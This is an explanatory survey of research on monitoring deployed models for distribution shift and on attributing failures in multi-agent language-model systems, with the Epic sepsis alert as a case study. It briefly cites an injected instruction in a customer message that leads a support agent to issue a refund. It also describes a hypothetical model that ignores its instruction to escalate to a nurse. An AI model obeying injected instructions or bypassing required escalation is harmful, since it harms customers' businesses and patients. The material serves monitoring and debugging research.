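Label shift can do harm even if the specialist reads each kind of picture as well as before. Suppose it finds damage in 90% of damaged eyes and clears 95% of healthy ones. About 1.2% of its "no damage" results are wrong when 10% of patients have damage, and about 4.3% are wrong when 30% do.

Concept shift is the hardest to detect. Suppose the specialist reads 3,000 pictures a day with 95% accuracy, and 600 of them show a pattern of bleeding that it always correctly grades "none or mild". If a new guideline reclassifies this pattern as "moderate", accuracy immediately drops to 75%, although the pictures are the same as before. A monitor that uses only the pictures can't detect this drop, however good its statistics are, because its scores and alarm rate stay the same. The same is true of a monitor of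 the specialist's grades or confidence, because the specialist computes both from the pictures.

Real changes often mix these types, and even a change in inputs can have several causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. For example, if the average recorded age of the service's patients rises, the patients may be older or the intake program may be misreading birth dates. The method reproduces each change on older data with known answers and measures the effect on the model. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally gave better estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help.

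### Comparing old and new samples

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same source. Suppose the eye specialist has long graded 5% of pictures "severe", but yesterday it gave that grade to 6.5% of 3,000. Chance alone typically moves the daily figure by

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 3,000) ≈ 0.004

or 0.4 percentage points. The rise is nearly four times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

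A picture has too many values to compare one by one. Engineers can instead train a classifier to tell old pictures from new ones, then test it on pictures it wasn't trained on. If the classifier does better than guessing, the data have changed.

These tests detect changes but don't show whether they are harmful. With 90,000 pictures from a month, a rise from 5% to 5.2% would be statistically significant, though it might only mean that a few more patients with severe damage had asked for help. With few pictures, the tests can miss a harmful shift.

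### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a specialist is calibrated, its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy. A drop in average confidence from 95% to 88% would then suggest that accuracy had also dropped to 88%, and engineers could calculate this estimate without knowing any of the correct answers.

The estimate is only as accurate as the calibration, which a shift can ruin. Under the new grading guideline, average confidence would stay at 95% while accuracy was 75%. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, point out that monitors without labels can guarantee a false-alarm rate only under assumptions about calibration that engineers can hardly verify.

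Another approach is to train a second model to predict the specialist's errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Amoukou and colleagues that uses such a model to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. But an error predictor learns from past errors, so it would also miss the effect of the guideline.

### Disagreement between models that agree on old data

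A method called Detectron trains extra classifiers to agree with the specialist on the old data and disagree with it as often as possible on the new data. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) explains that such disagreement is hard to achieve if the new inputs lie where the specialist generalises well. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that the inputs have moved to a region where the old data did not determine the answer.

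Detectron needs the original training data and new training runs every time it tests a batch. A hospital may not be allowed to keep those data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed an alternative called D3M, which avoids both:

1. During training, the model learns a range of plausible final layers instead of a single one.
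2. Engineers draw many batches of old pictures that they kept out of training. For each batch, they sample several versions of the model and record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the average prediction.
3. In use, they calculate the same figure for each new batch and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded figures.

The table shows how often four methods detected a shift known to reduce accuracy, with only 50 new examples and an allowed false-alarm rate of 10%. A false alarm here means an alarm when the data have not changed.

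| Method | Heart disease records from other hospitals | Newly collected everyday photographs | Tissue slides from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The disagreement methods did much better on the photographs, which differed only subtly from the old ones. On these photographs, the other two methods raised alarms about as often as they would have without any shift. But on the heart records, the simple classifier did best, and D3M's results varied widely between runs.

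Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, using models that predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and then applied it to older patients as well, accuracy fell clearly, and D3M detected the drop about as well as the best alternatives. D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data and the correct answers change. Like the other methods in the table, it examines only inputs and predictions, so it would not detect the new grading guideline.

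### Martingale tests

Engineers who repeat a test every day will eventually get a false alarm. If each daily test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. A martingale test controls the false-alarm rate no matter how long it runs.

The test works like a gambler who bets that the data have changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of *M*₀ = 1, and each new observation multiplies that wealth by a factor *b*ₜ:

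*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ · *b*ₜ

The bets must be fair or worse, meaning that *b*ₜ averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. A gambler in a fair game rarely gets rich, and Ville's inequality puts a number on this:

*P*(*M*ₜ ≥ 1/*α* at any time) ≤ *α*

If engineers raise the alarm when wealth reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the test runs for years.

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, base their bets on a neural network that tries to tell recent data from older data. Without a shift it can only guess, so it is right half the time. Their formula is

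*M*ₙ = e^*S* / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ

where *S* is the number of correct guesses out of *n*. Each correct guess multiplies the wealth by about 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, which averages to 1. Thirteen correct guesses in a row are enough to pass 100. If the network is right 80% of the time, reaching 100 takes about 26 guesses.

### Using two martingales to identify the shift

Hindy and colleagues ran two such tests at once on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. One martingale monitored the camera images, and the other monitored the system's outputs, which were estimates of the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline. The researchers expected a failing camera to affect mainly the images, and an unfamiliar airport to affect the aircraft's path as well.

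In 100 trials of each shift, the matching martingale raised an alarm after an average of 15 samples when the camera became noisy and 22 at a new airport. An older martingale method took 38 and 63 samples. Neither method raised a false alarm or missed a shift.

Both martingales eventually reacted to both shifts, so the diagnosis depends on which one raises the alarm first. In a further experiment, the image martingale took 16 samples to detect a noisy camera and the output martingale took 26. At the new airport, the image martingale took 23 samples and the output martingale took 16. The first alarm gave the right diagnosis every time for these two shifts. With a third martingale for brightness, the first alarm was right in 89% of brightness shifts.

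The diagnosis matters because the right repair depends on the cause. Camera noise raised the average squared prediction error from 0.17 to 0.89. Replacing the camera brought it back to 0.18, but retraining the model for a new environment reduced it only to 0.43. For the new airport, retraining cut the error from 0.77 to 0.23, while a new camera left it at 0.76. The researchers knew which shifts to expect and chose their monitors accordingly, but an unexpected shift could produce a misleading first alarm. Each extra martingale also adds its own risk of a false alarm, so two tests with a 1% limit each have a combined limit of 2%.

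### Slow reactions after a long quiet period

A martingale that keeps betting while nothing changes tends to lose its wealth. After 100 guesses with 50 correct, the test above would have about six millionths of a unit left. It would then need 44 correct guesses in a row, instead of 13, to reach 100 units. This is a serious weakness for a service that may run normally for months before a camera fails.

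*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves the problem by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, one of whom starts betting at each observation. Each gambler keeps its share until its turn, so some still have their full stake when the shift arrives. In one simulation, an earlier martingale method took 24 observations to detect an immediate shift but 216 to detect one that followed 4,000 normal observations. With the new method, the delay grew by only two to four observations each time the normal period before the shift became about 2.7 times as long. When 8,000 clean photographs preceded the shift, the typical delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method.

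Liu and colleagues proved that any test with a fixed limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm must take longer to detect a decline as the quiet period before it lengthens. Engineers who can accept occasional false alarms may prefer older methods such as CUSUM, which limit only how often false alarms occur and whose delay does not grow with the quiet period.

### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

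A martingale test on inputs raises an alarm for any lasting change it can detect, even a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds a second martingale that monitors the model's errors. When the input martingale detects a shift, the method starts reweighting older cases to match the new inputs, as in weighted conformal prediction. The error martingale then grows only if the reweighted cases do not account for the new errors.

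| Input martingale | Error martingale | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a shift | No alarm | Harmless change in inputs |
| Detects a shift | Alarm | Change in inputs too severe to correct by reweighting |
| No shift detected | Alarm | Concept shift |

In a test with medical spending data, a change in the mix of people made the model's prediction ranges slightly more reliable. An ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. When the relation between inputs and answers changed, WATCH took an average of 116 observations to detect it. A method that tracked the error rate directly, with the same 1% false-alarm limit, took 537.

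WATCH needs the correct answer to every request soon after the prediction, which the medical service does not have. It also assumes the reweighting is accurate. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem, which had omitted a condition on how new data may depend on the order of past data. The correction did not affect their experiments.

Zhang and colleagues need far fewer correct answers. Their method uses another model to label most of the data and corrects its bias with a few true labels:

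estimated error = *S*_unlabelled + (*T*_audited − *S*_audited)

Here *S* is the error rate estimated with the other model and *T* is the true error rate. Suppose a second eye model gives an estimated error rate of 8% on 1,500 new pictures. On 100 pictures that a doctor has also checked, the estimate is 7% but the true rate is 12%. The corrected estimate is 8 + (12 − 7) = 13%. The correction works however poor the second model is, although a poor one saves little time.

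The researchers supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step while gradually adding noise. The error passed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a method that used only the true labels. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test. The improvement over true labels alone was modest, and the researchers allowed a fairly high false-alarm rate of 25%.

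All these figures refer to the average error since monitoring began, which rises slowly when a decline comes late. If the eye specialist had a 5% error rate for 300 days and then 10%, the average would take another 75 days to reach 6%.

### What a few audited answers can detect

The simplest use of correct answers is to have a doctor check a random sample. To detect a fall in accuracy from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the number of cases needed is approximately

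*n* = [1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the formula gives about 150 cases. At 95% accuracy, a doctor would find seven or eight errors in those cases, and at 90%, about 15.

| Fall in accuracy | Audited cases | Days at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
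| 95% to 93% | about 820 | 82 |
| 95% to 90% | about 150 | 15 |
| 95% to 85% | about 44 | 5 |
| 95% to 75% | about 14 | 2 |

The last row shows the fall caused by the new guideline. Ten audits a day would probably reveal it within two days if the doctors apply that guideline, but no amount of unlabelled data could.

The sample must come from all the specialist's answers, not just those that other monitors flagged, or it will miss mistakes made with high confidence. The formula assumes that engineers test once, after collecting all the cases. Engineers who check the running total every day need a martingale or a similar method, which usually requires more cases.

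Random audits are slow to find a problem confined to one group. If one clinic supplies 150 of the 3,000 daily pictures, ten random audits a day will include one of its pictures every two days on average. Collecting 150 audited cases from that clinic would take about 300 days, so engineers may want to audit a larger share of the pictures from small clinics.

### The Epic sepsis alert

A hospital alert for sepsis shows what can happen without local audits. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

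*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model detected 33% of those cases and missed the other 1,709. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), so staff would have had to assess about eight alerted patients to find one with sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise.

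*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. The alerts may have been right, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the alert counts could show that something had changed but not whether the model had become worse.

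In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. False alarms remained common. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. The score needed to reach that detection rate ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a threshold that suits one hospital can be badly wrong for another. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

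Measured performance also depends on the method of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that the new version had an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when every score counted. With every score counted, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one.

Alerts can also change the data researchers use to judge them. The 2026 validation counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt both. This could make the model look more accurate than it is. The overall rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

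### When one component's update changes another's data

Engineers of hybrid systems often cause shifts themselves. Updating the router changes which requests each specialist receives, even if patients send the same pictures as before. Suppose the medical service has one eye specialist for ordinary pictures and another for difficult ones. An update moves 500 pictures of medium difficulty from the first to the second, and either specialist would read 440 of them correctly.

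| | Correct before the update | Correct after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist for ordinary pictures | 2,400 of 2,500 (96%) | 1,960 of 2,000 (98%) |
| Specialist for difficult pictures | 400 of 500 (80%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |
| Both together | 2,800 of 3,000 (93%) | 2,800 of 3,000 (93%) |

Both specialists appear to have improved, but patients receive no more correct answers than before. Reversing the update would make both appear worse. Engineers therefore have to measure the whole service's accuracy as well as each specialist's.

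Updating a specialist changes the inputs to whatever comes after it. If a new version of the eye specialist reports higher confidence, fewer pictures fall below the threshold for a nurse's review. The general model then receives doubtful grades that it did not receive before, and the nurses receive fewer but harder pictures. The rebuilt search index described earlier caused a similar problem for a language model that had not changed. Martingales computed on the results passed between components, which Hindy and colleagues also propose, could detect such a change but could not show whether it did harm.

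Engineers at least know when an update happens. Before release, they can run the old and new versions on the same stored requests, so that any difference comes from the update and not the patients. After release, the monitors need new reference data, or they will raise alarms about changes the engineers intended.

Comparing each update only with the previous version can hide a gradual loss of accuracy. If each of ten updates lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, it falls from 95% to 90%. Detecting any one of those drops would take about 12,000 audited cases, while detecting the total drop from a fixed target of 95% would take about 150.

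## Tracing a failure to the component that caused it

When a monitor or an audit reveals a wrong reply, engineers must find out which component to repair. An error often becomes visible in a different component from the one that caused it.

When the man in the invented medical service photographed the rash on his eyelid, the router sent the picture to the eye specialist, which returned "no damage", and the general model told him that his eye was healthy. He would complain about the general model's reply. An engineer who read the log might instead blame the eye specialist, because its output is plainly wrong. But the router had sent the specialist a picture outside its design domain, and the general model passed on the result. Retraining the specialist or the general model would not stop the router from making the same mistake with another picture of an eyelid.

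*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives a similar example. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and a support agent decides to obey it. The next step does the damage by issuing the refund, but it only carries out the earlier decision.

### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest error whose correction would have led to success:

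*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Here *τ* is the sequence of steps, and *Z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the sequence after someone corrects step *t* and the later steps change accordingly.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return, the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails:

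*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(*τ*₁…*τ*ₜ, *c*) = 1 for every continuation *c* }

The two definitions give different answers for this version of the eyelid case:

| Step | Component | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake program | Separates the picture from the text correctly |
| 2 | Router | Sends the eyelid picture to the eye specialist |
| 3 | Eye specialist | Returns "no damage" |
| 4 | General model | Sends a reassuring reply, although its instructions say to give a nurse any result that doesn't answer the patient's question |

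If the router had chosen the skin specialist, the man would have received a correct answer, so the earliest correctable error is step 2. The point of no return is step 4, because until then the general model could still have passed the case to a nurse.

Chen and colleagues chose their definition because some components are meant to catch earlier mistakes. Both answers are useful to engineers, who may want to repair the router and also find out why the general model didn't follow its instructions.

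Many failures have no point of no return, meaning an action that puts the goal out of reach. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 596 failed runs by customer-service agents and found such an action in only 66 of them (11%). In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task, so the researchers labelled the point where it gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that always named the last step was therefore right 67–96% of the time without reading the log, but it did little better than chance on failures with a confirmed point of no return. A method's accuracy is hard to interpret without comparing it with the accuracy of such a rule.

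### Naming the agent and naming the step

Zhang and colleagues introduced automated failure attribution for systems of language-model agents. A language model predicts which agent and step were responsible for a failure from the log of the run. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems that answered questions using tools such as web browsers. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

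The researchers tested three procedures, mainly with GPT-4o:

- Whole log: the model reads everything and then names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be wrong.
- Halving: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

The table averages the results over two types of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question. The token counts are for the type with longer logs.

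| Procedure | Right agent | Right step | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | – |

Reading the whole log identified the right agent more than half the time, but it found the right step less often than guessing would. Naming the agent is easier because a log has up to 130 steps but no more than five agents. An answer can also name the right agent for the wrong reason, if it points to the wrong step by the same agent.

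When a model reads the log step by step, one false alarm ends the search. If the model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the real error is at step 30, the chance that it reaches that step is 0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23. It also rereads the earlier steps each time, so the total amount of text it processes grows roughly with the square of the log's length.

Attribution worked better across many failures than on single ones. In the system with the longest logs, all three procedures identified the agent that caused the most failures, which may be enough to decide what to improve first. The difference between identifying the agent and identifying the step also matters less in a fixed sequence like the medical service's, where most components act only once per request.

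### What fuller records add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judged that for at least 21% of its failures, developers could not reliably identify the cause from such logs. In April 2026 they published TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from three systems. Its logs also contain each step's full input and metadata such as the task and the system's configuration. They gave GPT-4o a tool for looking up individual steps and removed parts of the logs to measure the effect.

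| Record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

Complete records nearly doubled the accuracy in identifying the step that caused a failure. Without a component's inputs, a reader can't tell whether it misused good information or never received it. Errors early in a run remained hard to find even with complete records. In one of the three systems, accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of the run and 52% for those in the last third.

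### Linking agents, steps and errors

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, August 2026) trained a small model to attribute failures instead of prompting a large one. The model computes a list of numbers for each step from its text and the steps before and after it. It combines an agent's steps into a description of that agent, then uses the description to reassess each step. An action that is normal for one agent can therefore look suspicious when another performs it. The model then scores every agent and every step and names the highest-scoring agent and step.

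On 790 test runs from TracerTraj, which also supplied its training data, the model named the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. An attribution model is also a specialist, and outside its training distribution, on Who&When, this one's accuracy fell to 45.7% for agents and 20.1% for steps without further training. Still, giving its scores as hints to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raised that model's step accuracy on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%.

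In October, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, described a method called EMFA that works backwards from the visible failure:

1. A language model finds the step where the failure becomes visible and traces which earlier steps supplied the information used there.
2. It goes through those steps in order and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or disappears.
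3. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an action without progress.
4. It selects up to two suspects from the spreading errors and two from the loops, and judges which correction would have prevented the failure.

Checking for loops matters because an agent can repeat a useless search without passing on a false statement. Removing this check lowered step accuracy on one part of Who&When from 50.0% to 33.3%.

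The results on TraceElephant and TracerTraj can't be compared because the failures and labels differ. The next table covers only Who&When. Where a paper reports the two types of system separately, the table gives an average weighted by the number of logs. No method received the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Language model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | GPT-4o | 52% | 10% |
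| Step by step | GPT-4o | 28% | 13% |
| ASCon alone | – | 46% | 20% |
| Whole log with ASCon's scores | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 43% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 69% | 45% |

EMFA used the same language model as the original procedures, so its advantage comes from the method. It still names the wrong step more often than the right one. Its last stage uses a language model to judge what a correction would have done, instead of rerunning the system to find out. The experts who labelled the data also relied on judgement and did not rerun the systems.

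### Replaying a run with one output corrected

Replay tests a suspected cause directly. Engineers restore the system to its state just before the suspected component ran, replace that component's output with a corrected one, and let the later components run as usual. In the eyelid case, they would change the router's choice to the skin specialist and check whether the reply is now right. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) explains that the earlier steps should stay fixed because a complete rerun costs more and may turn out differently for unrelated reasons.

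One successful replay proves little, because a language model can respond differently each time. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compare each correction with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action:

causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action

They ran five continuations of each. Their 62 failures came from simulated office tasks that the agent had failed repeatedly. Even so, when they repeated the original action at a random step as a placebo, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, they could have credited these successes to a worthless correction.

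Thirteen language models each proposed one correction per failure. In one case, an agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven models proposed a replacement email that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the original, a gain of 80 percentage points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, which reduced the number of successful continuations from that step from three of five to none. The best model overall, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points, but the test was too small to establish a ranking.

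Five repeats are enough to compare averages over many failures, but not to settle a single case. Suppose a correction succeeds 80% of the time and the original action 30%. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 5 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 5) ≈ 0.27

or 27 percentage points, more than half of the true difference of 50. With 50 runs of each, it falls to about nine points.

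The computation required grows quickly. Testing every step of a 20-step run, with five corrected and five original continuations each, takes 200 continuations. If these average ten steps, the replay executes about 2,000 steps. Chen and colleagues limited the computation by testing at most three suspects and watching only the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Replays of the medical service would also need a simulated version of anything that contacts patients or changes their records.

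Random variation can make a harmless step appear to have caused a failure. If engineers rerun an agent's decision at step 2, every later step can also turn out differently, including the one that caused the failure. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which rerunning the decision changes the outcome by more than chance would explain.

Repeating a run doesn't help if engineers restore the wrong state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored identical snapshots of 24 simulated situations in which tools sometimes failed at random. The replays differed from the original run in nine situations when failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common. The snapshots left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference. Five copies of each snapshot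 matched one another even before this fix, so engineers who compared only the copies would have missed the problem.

### What the log must record

A log that contains only the final reply and the name of the chosen specialist would not have explained the eyelid case. The medical service would need at least the following for each request:

| Record | What engineers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The router's scores for all specialists | Whether it nearly chose correctly or was confidently wrong |
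| Versions of all models, prompts, tables and thresholds | Whether the failure began with an update, and what to restore for a replay |
| Each component's exact input | Whether it misread a good picture or received a badly cropped one |
| Each component's raw output, including probabilities | Whether a later component changed the result or dropped a warning |
| Abstentions and monitor scores, including scores below the threshold | Whether a component declined and another answered anyway |
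| The state of any random-number generator | How to reproduce the run exactly |

Abstentions are easy to leave out of a log because they produce no answer. Suppose the eye specialist marks a photograph as ungradable and the general model writes "no damage". If the log stores only grades, the specialist's field is empty, and an engineer might conclude that the specialist crashed. The full record would show that it correctly abstained.

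Such logs contain photographs and medical histories, so the service also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. Some online models can't be replayed exactly, however detailed the log is. Shah notes that their answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. When they do, engineers can compare only success rates over many runs.

### When attribution has no single answer

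A failure may occur only when two errors happen together. In the melanoma case, the skin specialist called the mole harmless, and the general model ignored the patient's report that it was bleeding. Correcting either error would have prevented the false reassurance, so replaying the case with one error corrected at a time makes each component look fully responsible.

When a failure occurs only if the specialist and the general model both make errors, the Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide the blame between them. It adds the errors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the outcome. If the specialist's error is added first, the failure appears only when the general model's error is added, so the general model gets all the blame. In the opposite order the specialist gets all of it, so each receives half on average. Shah recovered nearly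 this split, 0.44 and 0.45, in a simulated case with a known answer. These shares are fair, but they do not measure how easy each component would be to repair.

Replay can also fail to identify either component when two are at fault. Suppose the drug program misses a dangerous interaction and the general model states the wrong dose in the same reply. Correcting either error alone leaves the other, so the reply is still harmful and neither correction appears to help. Separate errors like these may explain some of the five failures that no model in Canale and Soulis's test could repair with a single action.

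Experts also disagree about what a component should have done. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to write code. The researchers kept all the answers and ranked each step by how many experts had marked it. They argue that tests with only one accepted answer underrate language models, because they count other reasonable answers as wrong.

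Sometimes every component does what its developers specified and the system still fails. In the case of the child's sore throat, suppose the specification requires the router to choose the highest-scoring specialist. The router follows that rule, and the skin specialist names the skin condition that best matches the picture. Replaying the request with either of the other specialists would also fail. Only an abstention would succeed, and the specification doesn't allow one, so engineers have to change the specification before they can repair any component.
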